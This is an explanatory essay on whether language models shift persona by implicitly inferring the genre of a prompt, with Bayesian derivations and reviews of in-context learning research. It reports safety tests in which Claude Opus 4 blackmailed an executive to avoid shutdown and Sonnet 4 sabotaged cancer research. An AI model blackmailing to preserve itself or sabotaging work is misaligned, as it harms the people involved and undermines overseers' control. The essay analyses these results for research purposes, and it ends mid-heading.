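# Implicit Bayesian inference over genre as an explanation of persona shifts in language models

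## What the hypothesis claims

Large language models sometimes change character in the middle of a conversation or task. An assistant that had been courteous may begin to threaten, scheme or lie. The genre-inference hypothesis is one of several competing explanations. It starts from the fact that a language model continues text, and that the right continuation depends on what kind of text it is. According to the hypothesis, if the opening of a task resembles the opening of a thriller closely enough, the model's output drifts towards what a character in a thriller would say and do.

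*Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known case, a safety test in which researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the AI system down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair to his wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a text-only version, the model played an email agent called Alex, whose assigned goal clashed with the firm's new direction, and Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. When the researchers removed the clash of goals and left only the threat of replacement, it chose blackmail in 86. With neither, it never did. Nobody had asked for blackmail, and these models normally refuse harmful requests. The designers had closed off gentler options by making the chief executive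 unreachable and having colleagues already try to change the executive's mind. Removing alternatives in this way is a sensible experimental control, but it is also how thriller writers corner a protagonist.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, meaning that none of them behaved this way. The earlier results prompted Anthropic to look for a cause, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) present the company's diagnosis in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They mainly attributed it to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover situations in which the model acts through tools. In situations that safety training doesn't cover, they suggest, the model falls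 back on what it learned from text at large. They suggest that Claude then "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaves as one would expect of an AI in such a story.

The first supporting evidence comes from varying the AI's name. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate of bad behavior was still high under its own name. This fits the idea that the model can write several characters and that a name helps determine which one it writes. It is weaker evidence about the role of drama, because a model would show the same gap if its safety training had only tied good conduct to the word "Claude".

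### From prediction to belief

A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. This distribution is written $p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$, where $x_i$ is the next token and $x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}$ are the earlier ones. To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The first stage of training produces a base model by adjusting the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts existing documents well, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, largely by training it on dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant and reinforcing the replies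 that the developers prefer.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour still changes with the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although many other facts about Curie would complete the sentence grammatically. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Xie and colleagues propose that the model does this by inferring something unstated that the examples share.

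An unstated fact of this kind is a latent variable, one that is not observed directly but would help predict the words. A document's author and genre are both latent variables. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows a network inferring the type of author in a toy setting. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles, each by a single author. One type of author believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The articles were unsigned. After a small network had learned to predict them, a simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89 percent of the time, so the inferred author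 type affected the text. Andreas stresses that real documents do not come from such tidy types.

Bayes's rule tells an ideal reasoner how to infer a latent variable. For two hypotheses about a text it is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{thriller}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{office record}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{thriller})}{P(\text{office record})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{thriller})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{office record})}$$

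The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the belief before any evidence. The second compares likelihoods, or how well each hypothesis predicts the text. Their product is the posterior odds, the belief after the evidence. As an invented example, if one email archive in a hundred belongs to a thriller, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose an email exposing an affair is 30 times as likely in a thriller as in an office record and, given the affair, an email setting a shutdown for this afternoon is another 20 times as likely. The posterior odds are then 600 to 99, or about 6 to 1.

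Suppose that blackmail follows in half of such thrillers and in one in a thousand office records. The predicted probability of blackmail, averaged over both hypotheses in proportion to the belief in each, then rises from about 0.6 percent to about 43 percent. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. The two emails alone produce the increase, although neither contains an instruction to misbehave.

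The hypothesis can be true even if the neural network never carries out this multiplication. "Implicit" means only that the network's predictions are roughly what they would be if something in it kept track of the odds, and "belief" is meant in the same limited sense.

### Characters, and what readers expect of them

A persona is the character, with its traits and aims, whose words the model is producing. In an example from Andreas, a version of GPT-3 continued a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and the model's text went on to explain why this was wrong. The model had the same knowledge of physics both times. In a chat model, the default persona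 is the Assistant. A persona shift is any move away from the current persona, whether caused by context or further training.

*Cognitive perspectives on the role of genre in reading comprehension*, by McCarthy, van de Ven and colleagues, defines a genre as a family of texts that resemble one another in many ways at once, including purpose, content, structure and style. A text can belong to a genre to a greater or lesser degree, or to two genres at once, and readers judge membership probabilistically, which makes genre a natural candidate for Bayesian treatment. Recognising one feature also leads readers to expect others. For example, "Once upon a time" leads a reader to expect a certain content and structure. The definition includes textbooks and newspapers, but the genres relevant to persona shifts are those that carry expectations about plot and character, such as the thriller or the romantic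 comedy.

Genre expectations change how people read and what they remember, even when the text is the same. In the classic experiment, reported in *Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension*, Zwaan (1994) gave people identical texts labeled as either literary stories or news stories. Those who thought they were reading literature read more slowly and remembered the wording better, while those who thought they were reading news remembered the described situation better.

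The effect has not held up well. McCarthy and colleagues report that a 2021 attempt to reproduce it failed. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told more than 1,700 online participants that a short story was either fictional or based on true events, and found no sign that this changed how they read. They suggest that readers respond to the type of text they think they are reading, such as a newspaper or a novel, rather than to whether they believe the events are real. In the experiment behind *The literary genre effect* (2019), a single word turned a realist story into science fiction, but readers' comprehension and effort at inference stayed the same. So a label alone affects human readers a little, or perhaps not at all. These results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they may seem, because the studies mostly measured memory, absorption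 and effort, while the hypothesis concerns what a reader expects to happen next. A language model also usually gets its evidence about genre from the body of the text.

In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) asked people to name the culprit at successive stages of a detective story, and compared them with a simulated "gullible" reader, a language model set up to take clues at face value. People did better on the Sherlock Holmes stories as a group, but worse on "The Man with the Twisted Lip". Wagner, Keydar and Abend suggest, but did not test, that people expected a twist and so discounted the obvious suspect, who in this story was the right one. If so, readers' knowledge of the genre overrode the plain evidence about a character, and misled them because the story did not follow the genre's usual pattern.

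A language model's prediction of the next words is also its output, so a mistake about genre that would be harmless in a human reader could have real effects. A model that mistakes its situation for a thriller might predict blackmail and so write the threatening message, which would be sent if software connects the model's output to an email account.

The parts of this account came together over about five years. Xie and colleagues (2021) proved that, under idealised conditions, a perfect predictor of documents would infer the latent concept behind a prompt. Andreas (2022) treated the latent variable as an author with beliefs and goals. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) described language models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate. In "The Waluigi Effect" (2023), Cleo Nardo argued that a model trained to write a well-behaved character may switch to writing its opposite,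 partly because stories often contain such reversals. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah credited Andreas and janus and combined these ideas into the view that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can write. Most of this work is about authors and characters, and genre enters mainly as a reason why one character should be more likely than another.

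### Three claims of different strength

Kutasov and colleagues' remark about a dramatic story can be read in more than one way. Claim (a) is that the model represents the present text as fiction, in which the executive isn't real and the villainy is a part to play. A result from the blackmail study bears on this claim. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and ran the scenario 500 times. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real (21.4 percent of all runs), and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that it was in an evaluation (64.8 percent of all runs).

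The simplest form of claim (a) predicts the opposite, that a model is more likely to blackmail when it judges that nothing is real. But this result does not refute the claim.

The researchers sorted runs into "real" and "evaluation" afterwards, by what the model had written, instead of assigning them beforehand, so some other factor could explain both the model's statement and its action. An evaluation is also different from a story. A character in a thriller believes the danger is real, and a model writing that character would have the character say so.

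According to claim (b), the genre-inference hypothesis proper, the model holds a belief about genre, in the thin sense above, and that belief selects the character whether or not the model takes the text to be fiction. Factual genres, such as true-crime books and newspaper reports of blackmail, can describe the same kinds of events as thrillers. A model could therefore assign high probability to the text being one in which a cornered party strikes back, while leaving open whether the events were invented. Hartung and colleagues suggest something similar about human readers, also distinguishing the type of text from whether it is true.

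Claim (c) is that patterns learned from fiction carry over to real situations that resemble them, without the model having any belief about genre. Mark Keavney holds something like this view in *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*. Stories about an AI whose goals diverge from its makers' are common in science fiction, and he thinks they probably outnumber stories of well-behaved AIs in the training data. A model that has learned this pattern might reproduce it when a real task involves a similar conflict. He rejects claim (a), since he is not suggesting that misaligned models think they are in a story. His position on claim (b) is less clear, because he also expects dramatic wording to strengthen the pattern, and he ran an experiment on prompted scenarios to look for signs of this.

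If claim (a) were the whole explanation, a contrived test would reveal little about how a model behaves in a real office. If (b) is true, the model may misbehave in a real office when the emails happen to read like a plot. If (c) is true, it may do so even when the emails are dull, provided that an AI in them faces replacement. Evidence from training does not easily separate (b) from (c). Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct, but the stories could have done this either by changing the characters the model associates with a genre or by giving it a better pattern to copy. A sharper test would keep the facts of the scenario and rewrite it in flat office prose. This should make blackmail rarer if a belief about genre drives it, but not if the situation alone is enough.

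## How predicting text leads to inferring the kind of document

Claim (b) holds only if a language model keeps track of what kind of text it is continuing. Nobody trains it to sort documents, but its training text mixes many types, and it can predict the words in a document more accurately if it infers the document's type.

### The best forecast for a mixed corpus

Suppose that each document in a corpus comes about in two steps. Someone picks a type $g$ with probability $p(g)$, then writes a text in the manner of that type. Let $x$ be the opening of a document and $y$ a possible continuation. The share of documents that open with $x$ and go on with $y$ is a sum over the types:

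$$p(x,y)=\sum_g p(g)\,p(x\mid g)\,p(y\mid g,x)$$

To find how often $y$ follows $x$, divide by $p(x)$, the share of documents that open with $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_g p(y\mid g,x)\,\frac{p(g)\,p(x\mid g)}{p(x)}=\sum_g p(y\mid g,x)\,p(g\mid x)$$

The fraction is Bayes's rule, and the result is the posterior predictive for any number of types. So far, this describes only the frequencies in a corpus with several sources, not how a neural network behaves.

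The network comes in through the way training scores it. The penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that had 50 percent costs 0.69, and one that had 1 percent costs 4.6. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out why the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss. Write $\xi$ for the true distribution of text in the corpus and $\pi$ for the model's. The model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

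$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log \pi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log \xi(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so a model at the minimum makes the same predictions as the formula, however it computes them.

In the simplest case, Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own bias, with all biases equally common. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the best forecast for the chance of heads on the next flip is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which starts at 50 percent and reaches 75 percent after eight heads in ten flips. To predict such sequences well, a network has to adapt to each coin while its weights stay fixed. The coin's bias is analogous to a document's genre.

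*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) separates two of the argument's conditions: some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the ideal forecasts, and training must find it. Neither is guaranteed. Genewein and colleagues add that a large model may also fall short because of limited data or inputs unlike the training text, though they expect models to approach the ideal as they improve. Training also minimizes average error over the corpus, so a model can come very close to the minimum and still predict badly on a kind of text that hardly ever occurs there. Text in which an AI agent reads a fictional firm's email is probably that rare.

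Another limit is that the derivation does not depend on $g$ being a genre. It holds equally well if $g$ is the author or the year of publication, so good prediction alone cannot show that a model tracks genre rather than another such variable. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of things for a reader to work out, from language through genre and author to attitude.

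How quickly uncertainty about the source shrinks depends on how the sources differ. In one toy corpus, half the sequences mention a Mr. Dursley and the other half a Mr. Wonka. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, learned to give both names substantial probability at first and to predict the right one confidently after a single mention. Two sources can also share a vocabulary but allow different sequences, or allow the same sequences and differ only in how often each occurs. In this last case, an ideal reader never rules out either source completely. Thrillers and office records mostly differ in this way, since affairs and deadlines occur in both, but at different rates.

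### An office record or a thriller

Each such cue multiplies the odds, as in the earlier example of the two emails. In a new example with invented numbers, the prior probability is 0.98 for an office record and 0.02 for a thriller. An email exposing an affair is 50 times more likely in a thriller, so it raises the probability of a thriller to about 0.51. A second cue that is 10 times more likely in a thriller raises it to about 0.91.

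Multiplying by 50 and then by 10 assumes that the cues are independent given the genre: among thrillers alone, and among office records alone, seeing the first cue does not change the chance of the second. In general the second factor has to be the ratio for the second cue after the first has already appeared:

$$\frac{P(c_1,c_2\mid \text{thriller})}{P(c_1,c_2\mid \text{office})}=\frac{P(c_1\mid \text{thriller})}{P(c_1\mid \text{office})}\times\frac{P(c_2\mid c_1,\text{thriller})}{P(c_2\mid c_1,\text{office})}$$

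Suppose the second cue is a plea to keep the affair quiet. Alone, it may well be 10 times more likely in a thriller, but mainly because affairs are more common there. Once the affair is known, the plea is unsurprising in either genre and should barely change the odds. Dependence between cues can also make them stronger evidence together than they are separately. An affair and a shutdown deadline might each be fairly ordinary in an office, but the combination suggests a thriller. The table shows the result for different strengths of the second cue, again with invented numbers.

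| Second cue, once the first is known | Factor | Probability of a thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing new | 1 | 0.51 |
| Mostly implied by the first | 2 | 0.67 |
| Independent of the first | 10 | 0.91 |
| More telling in combination | 30 | 0.97 |

An ideal predictor doesn't need to assume that pieces of evidence are independent, because it conditions on the whole text $x$ at once. A cruder predictor that treated every repetition as new evidence would become far too confident. If two emails reported the same affair, it would apply the factor of 50 twice and reach a probability of 0.98, even though the second email added almost no information.

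In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-3 to supply the last word of a passage, with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 69.8 percent with five short examples, 69.6 percent with the same five repeated, and 71.4 percent with ten different ones. Duplicates did not help, as one would hope, but the differences are small, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model had become overconfident.

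Even an ideal reader is wrong about some documents. At a probability of 0.91, about one archive in eleven with both cues is a real office record, and the forecast for that office will be badly off although the reader made no mistake. Riechers and colleagues showed the same effect by training transformers on coins of several biases and then testing them on a fair one. Prediction at first got worse with more context. With three equally common coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time, for example, the forecast for heads starts at 50 percent, which is right for the fair coin, and a single head moves it to about 58 percent. Further flips correct the error. In a document, the correction has to come from further text, and a test scenario may not include any that points back to an ordinary office.

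### Xie and colleagues' proof, step by step

Xie and colleagues showed that a perfect predictor would infer the concept behind a prompt. This is less obvious than it sounds, because prompts often look nothing like training documents. For example, a prompt might be a bare list of unrelated people and their nationalities, but encyclopedias aren't written that way.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves through a series of unseen states and emits a token at each. The probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and the latent concept $\theta$ is the table of these probabilities. The process draws one concept at the start of each document and keeps it throughout. In short biographies, for instance, the text tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation,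 and a different concept would produce a different usual order.

A prompt is structured differently from a training document. It consists of $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, followed by an unfinished example for the model to complete. All the examples follow one concept, $\theta^*$, but each starts afresh, which creates the mismatch with training documents. In a training document "German" might lead to "physicist", whereas in the prompt it leads to "Mahatma Gandhi". Transitions like this are improbable under every concept, including the correct one. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning typically assume that the evidence comes from the process that the model describes, so they do not cover this case.

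The proof compares each rival concept $\theta$ with the correct one. Apart from the prior, the weight of the rival relative to $\theta^*$ in the posterior predictive is

$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

Here $r_n$ is the average evidence per example in the rival's favour. If it settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.5, the rival has less than 1 percent of the correct concept's weight after ten examples.

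Whether $r_n$ does settle below zero depends on what Xie and colleagues call distinguishability:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}$$

The left side adds up, over the tokens of an example, how much the two concepts' predictions differ. The right side is an upper bound on the error caused by the unnatural joins at the start of each example and at the delimiter. Longer examples add terms to the left side without changing the right side, so they make the concepts easier to tell apart.

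Xie and colleagues' main theorem is that if every rival meets this condition, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best answer under the correct concept as the number of examples grows without limit. In that limit, no other method could make fewer errors. Where some rivals are too similar to rule out, they prove, under further assumptions, that the extra error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. This is because concepts that are hard to tell apart make nearly the same predictions, so confusing them adds little error.

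The argument so far concerns a perfect predictor. To see whether trained networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues built GINC (Generative IN-Context learning), a synthetic dataset of 1,000 training documents and about 10 million tokens, drawn from a uniform mixture of five concepts. Its "words" are arbitrary letter strings from vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150, and its hidden states pair an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality. The researchers trained transformers of different sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They then tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples.

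Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, as the theory predicts. With the smallest vocabulary, 64 examples and 10 tokens per example, transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers reached 60, 81 and 85 percent, while the LSTM reached 96 percent. With the largest vocabulary, all of them scored between 93 and 99 percent, because a more varied vocabulary reveals more about the hidden state. The LSTM's lead may be peculiar to this dataset, since it works similarly to a hidden Markov model.

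The most informative results are the three cases in which the transformer failed to learn from the examples in its prompt. When the training data contained a single concept, extra examples did not help, which makes sense if learning from examples amounts to choosing among concepts. Training on random transitions also failed, even though it exposed the transformer to every pair of tokens, so having seen the pairs was not enough. And when the prompts followed concepts that were absent from training, the transformer never learned them.

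GINC also reproduced some irregularities of real language models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. In one variant of the data, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unusual structure interfered with prediction at first.

### What does not carry over to natural text and genre

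The proof holds the concept constant throughout a document and draws it from a known family, but genre is less clear-cut. For *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification* (2022), which is unrelated to GINC, annotators labelled web texts by genre. They agreed fully on the main label for 73 percent of the texts, partly for 19 percent and not at all for 8 percent. Nearly half of the complete disagreements involved texts with features of many genres or of none. *Beyond the English Web* (2021), which studies a closely related way of classifying web text, notes that documents do not always fit separate classes and may be better described as points in a continuous space.

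The posterior predictive still applies when a document mixes genres or belongs to one only by degree, because $g$ can represent the mixture or the degree, with an integral replacing the sum. But the idea that the posterior settles on one genre and rules out the others is then less accurate. A document can also change type partway, as when someone pastes a news story into an email.

Hidden Markov models also describe natural text poorly. Each state depends only on the one before it, so a single state has to hold everything that matters about the past. In a thriller, that includes who knows what and what someone promised forty pages earlier. One could add states to hold all this, but then it becomes less clear what counts as the concept. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that one can merge a finite collection of such models,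 one per task, into a single large model, where the "concept" is simply part of the hidden state. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), other researchers have defined the concept as a topic, or as the task that the examples illustrate. Genre would be one more choice, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

Xie and colleagues also assume that delimiters reveal little about the concept. In real documents, layout is often the clearest sign of type. For example, a "From:" line suggests an email, and a scene heading suggests a screenplay. The failure of this assumption helps the genre-inference hypothesis because layout gives a model more evidence about genre. However, it also gives the model more ways to be misled by formatting unrelated to the plot.

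Two further gaps matter more for persona shifts. First, the theorem covers what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas the hypothesis often has to explain a change after a handful of cues. Second, the proof assumes that one of the concepts generated the prompt, so there is a correct answer to converge on. A safety test that researchers wrote to resemble an office inbox is, strictly speaking, neither an office record nor a thriller. A predictor can at best find the nearest fit among the types it knows, and the theorem does not determine which type that will be.

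Despite the failure on unseen concepts, models may be able to do more than select a concept they learned in training. Mao and colleagues call such selection skill recognition and treat Xie and colleagues' theory as its leading account. They distinguish it from skill learning, in which a model learns a new rule from the prompt, and cite experiments in which small transformers seem to do this with mathematical functions. Inferring a document type would be skill recognition. Mao and colleagues also observe that the work on recognition relies on synthetic data or pure theory, which leaves open how real language models retrieve a concept.

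### Signs that models infer document type

An early model separated the two factors of the formula. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at the software company Salesforce trained a network of 1.63 billion parameters on text preceded by a control code, a word naming the source or kind of text. After the opening "A knife", the code for horror led to a scream and a spider with burning tears, while the code for product reviews led to a tool that "does the job well". The control code supplies $g$, so the model computes $p(y\mid g,x)$, the prediction once the type of text is given.

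Keskar and colleagues also used the model to infer which code best fit a passage. They multiplied the passage's probability under each code by a prior, then ranked the codes. A complaint about a landlord's lawsuit was most typical of a legal advice forum, and the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet was most typical of Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. The method was sensitive to small changes in the text. The top-ranked code for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't.

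Priors based on the actual shares of the training data favoured large sources so heavily that Keskar and colleagues gave every code an equal prior instead. With equal priors in the invented office example, the first cue alone would raise the probability of a thriller to 98 percent.

Keskar and colleagues did the Bayesian step themselves, outside the network. Their result therefore shows that a language model can learn how likely a passage is in each type of document, but it doesn't show that a model without codes uses this knowledge when it predicts.

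More recently, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then continued with the technical data at the end of a Jupyter notebook, including the Python version (3.12.7), rather than writing a poem. Jupyter notebooks are files that combine code with text and results. Such a request could well appear in one, in code that calls a language model, so the continuation is sensible.

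This is a single example, though Marks and colleagues say that such behaviour is typical of their chat models outside a chat. Sampling probably also played a part. The bare request fits many kinds of file, and a model that assigns some probability to each still has to produce one token at a time. Once it had produced the first bit of notebook punctuation, that punctuation became strong evidence for a notebook. A model can therefore continue a document confidently as a notebook even if it initially gave that type a low probability. A notebook has no plot or characters, so the example concerns document type rather than genre.

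Document type also doesn't decide everything. In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would determine whether the model got a task it likes (heads) or a harmful one it dislikes (tails). When asked to continue the user's message, the model assigned 88 percent probability to heads and 1 percent to tails. Across 50 variants of the test, it continued to favor the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50 percent. Marks and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 would not continue a plain list of instructions for making a biological weapon, even when the list was not part of a chat. Some of the Assistant's traits evidently persist in text that the Assistant is not writing, and a prediction based on document type alone would miss them.

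In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelling training documents helps a model learn to infer their type. They used artificial text generated from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into other symbols until the sequence is finished. Their grammars had five levels with two alternative rule sets at each, giving 32 combinations. For some models, half the training sequences began with labels for one, three or all five levels. Another model was trained without labels. None of the models received labels at test time.

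Labels made the models worse at inferring the rule sets from the first few tokens. Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the rule sets from each network's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models that had seen three or five levels of labels, but clearly better than chance on the model that had seen none. After 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had mostly closed. When completing a sequence from its first five tokens, the unlabelled model produced a grammatical result 81 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the model with three levels of labels and zero for the model with five. Given 25 tokens, the same three models succeeded 82, 88 and 83 percent of the time, respectively. The completion test is less direct, because it accepts a sequence that mixes rule sets as long as some combination of the rules allows it.

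Higuchi and colleagues' explanation adds a step to the posterior predictive. In their account, a model first infers the label from the text, then infers the grammar from the text and the label. Training with labels improves the second step much more than the first. The first step is easy when the prompt is long, so training with labels helps in that case.

Oddly, all these models predicted equally well. Without labels, their average loss differed by no more than 0.0005 at any position that Higuchi and colleagues report, including the fifth token, where their ability to infer the type differed most. This does not contradict the theorem about the minimum, since the models may not have reached it. But it weakens the practical inference that a model that predicts text well must be good at identifying the type of text. There is a hint of the same thing in GINC, where the 16-layer transformer beat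 the 12-layer one on prompts despite having an identical loss, though the margins of error overlap.

Real training text comes with many labels, such as web addresses, title pages and bylines. If Higuchi and colleagues' result carries over, a model that learned from such text may be worse than expected at judging genre from a few unlabelled sentences. This weakness should matter much less for an agent that has read a whole inbox.

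## How a belief about genre would change a character

A model could recognise a thriller perfectly well and still write nothing out of the ordinary. For a belief about genre to change behaviour, genres have to differ in the characters they contain. The posterior predictive therefore needs a second hidden variable, the persona $c$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_g\sum_c p(y\mid c,g,x)\,p(c\mid g,x)\,p(g\mid x)$$

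The first factor is the probability that this character, in this genre, would continue with $y$. The second is the probability of each character in that genre, given what the text has shown of them. The third is the belief about genre, given the text so far.

In the invented office example, the probability of a thriller started at 0.02 and reached 0.91 after two cues. Suppose that the AI in the text is either a loyal assistant, who never resorts to blackmail, or a schemer, who does so with probability 0.8 when cornered. If half of thrillers make the AI a schemer, but only one office record in 800 does, blackmail has probability 0.4 in a thriller and 0.001 in an office record. The forecasts before and after the cues are

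$$0.02\times0.4+0.98\times0.001\approx0.009$$

$$0.91\times0.4+0.09\times0.001\approx0.36$$

An email about the executive's affair raises the predicted probability that the AI will scheme only because affairs and scheming AIs are both more common in thrillers than in other genres.

In the example, a schemer is equally dangerous in every genre, but the full formula does not require this. The term $p(y\mid c,g,x)$ allows a character's behaviour to vary with genre, so a schemer in a romantic comedy might send the threat to the wrong person and then apologise.

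### The same forecast without genre

A simpler model leaves genre out and lets the cues bear on the character directly:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c,x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

In the example, the prior probability of a schemer, averaged over both genres, is about 0.011. If the two cues together are about 74 times as likely in a text with a scheming AI as in one without, the probability of a schemer rises to 0.46 and the forecast of blackmail to 0.36. These values must match the earlier ones exactly, because summing over genres turns the two-level formula into the one-level formula. A single rate of blackmail is therefore not enough to show that genre affected it.

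*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a one-level description, in which the persona is the hidden variable and the evidence is a list of first-person statements that one persona, such as a psychopath, would make. The model then has to produce another such statement. This set-up doesn't include genre or need it, because the statements are direct evidence about whoever is making them.

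The two accounts give different predictions once one specifies in advance which cues bear on the character. If cues act through a belief about genre, then chapter headings and overheated prose should change the AI's conduct even though they have nothing to do with the AI. They should also change the other characters, so that the executive's colleagues begin to talk like people in a thriller. And the cues should stop affecting the forecasts of a reader who already knows the genre. In the two-level example, if a trustworthy catalogue entry established that the archive was an office record, the forecast of blackmail would stay at 0.001 however many affairs came to light, whereas it would still rise if the affair were direct evidence of a scheming AI.

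Both routes probably operate in real texts. An email in which the AI itself plots against a colleague is evidence about the AI in any genre, so the middle factor of the two-level formula depends on $x$ as well as $g$.

### Praise that backfires

An early argument for the genre route concerns flattery. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo writes that people at the time often prompted language models by introducing the answering character as smart, honest and equipped with an encyclopedia. This should help, since characters introduced this way on the internet are more likely to answer correctly. But some users went much further and described a Jane with an IQ of 9000, unlimited computing power and perfect honesty.

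Nardo argues that extravagant praise makes a model's answers worse. Nobody describes a real person that way, so the text is probably fiction, and probably bad fiction. In bad fiction, a genius wins at chess and invents gadgets but makes stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a praised character answers hard questions correctly 95 percent of the time in factual text and 60 percent in fiction. If modest praise leaves the probability of fiction at 0.1, the expected accuracy is 91.5 percent. If extravagant praise raises that probability to 0.9, the expected accuracy falls to 63.5 percent.

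The Jane example is a better argument for genre than the blackmail example, because the simplest one-level model predicts the opposite. That model treats praise only as evidence about Jane, so more praise should make her more competent. If accuracy rose with moderate praise and fell with absurd praise, that would support the second level. Nardo did not measure this, and a commenter on the post complained about the omission. The only question in the example is the capital of France, which is so easy that even a badly written genius character would answer it correctly.

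Nardo thinks that adding a sentence saying the story about Jane is completely true would also fail to repair the prompt. That sentence would be part of the text, so a reader who doubts the story can doubt it too. Nardo borrows a phrase for this from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, usually translated as "there is no outside-text". A prompt has no equivalent of a printed book's preface or blurb, which can vouch for the contents from outside.

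In Bayesian terms, an assurance of truth is evidence of truth only to the extent that it is more common in true documents than in false ones. Insistent assurances may well be more common in false ones. If one factual document in 1,000 insists that every word is true, and one tall tale in 200 does, adding the sentence multiplies the odds of a tall tale by five. An invoice number would be better evidence that the document is factual, since few storytellers bother to invent one. So Nardo's argument shows that no sentence in a prompt can settle whether the document is factual, but some sentences can still make it more likely.

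Training can give a model a marker for truth that a prompt cannot. A commenter on Nardo's post suggested reserving a special token that appears nowhere on the internet and, during training, placing it only before statements known to be true. Nardo had been considering a similar idea. The commenter doubted that the token would keep its meaning for questions whose answers the trainers could not check, and another commenter pointed out that more plausible hypotheses about the token would fit the same training examples. Chat models do have reserved markers that users cannot type, but these separate the user's words from the Assistant's and do not guarantee that the situation the user describes is real.

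### The rebel behind the rule

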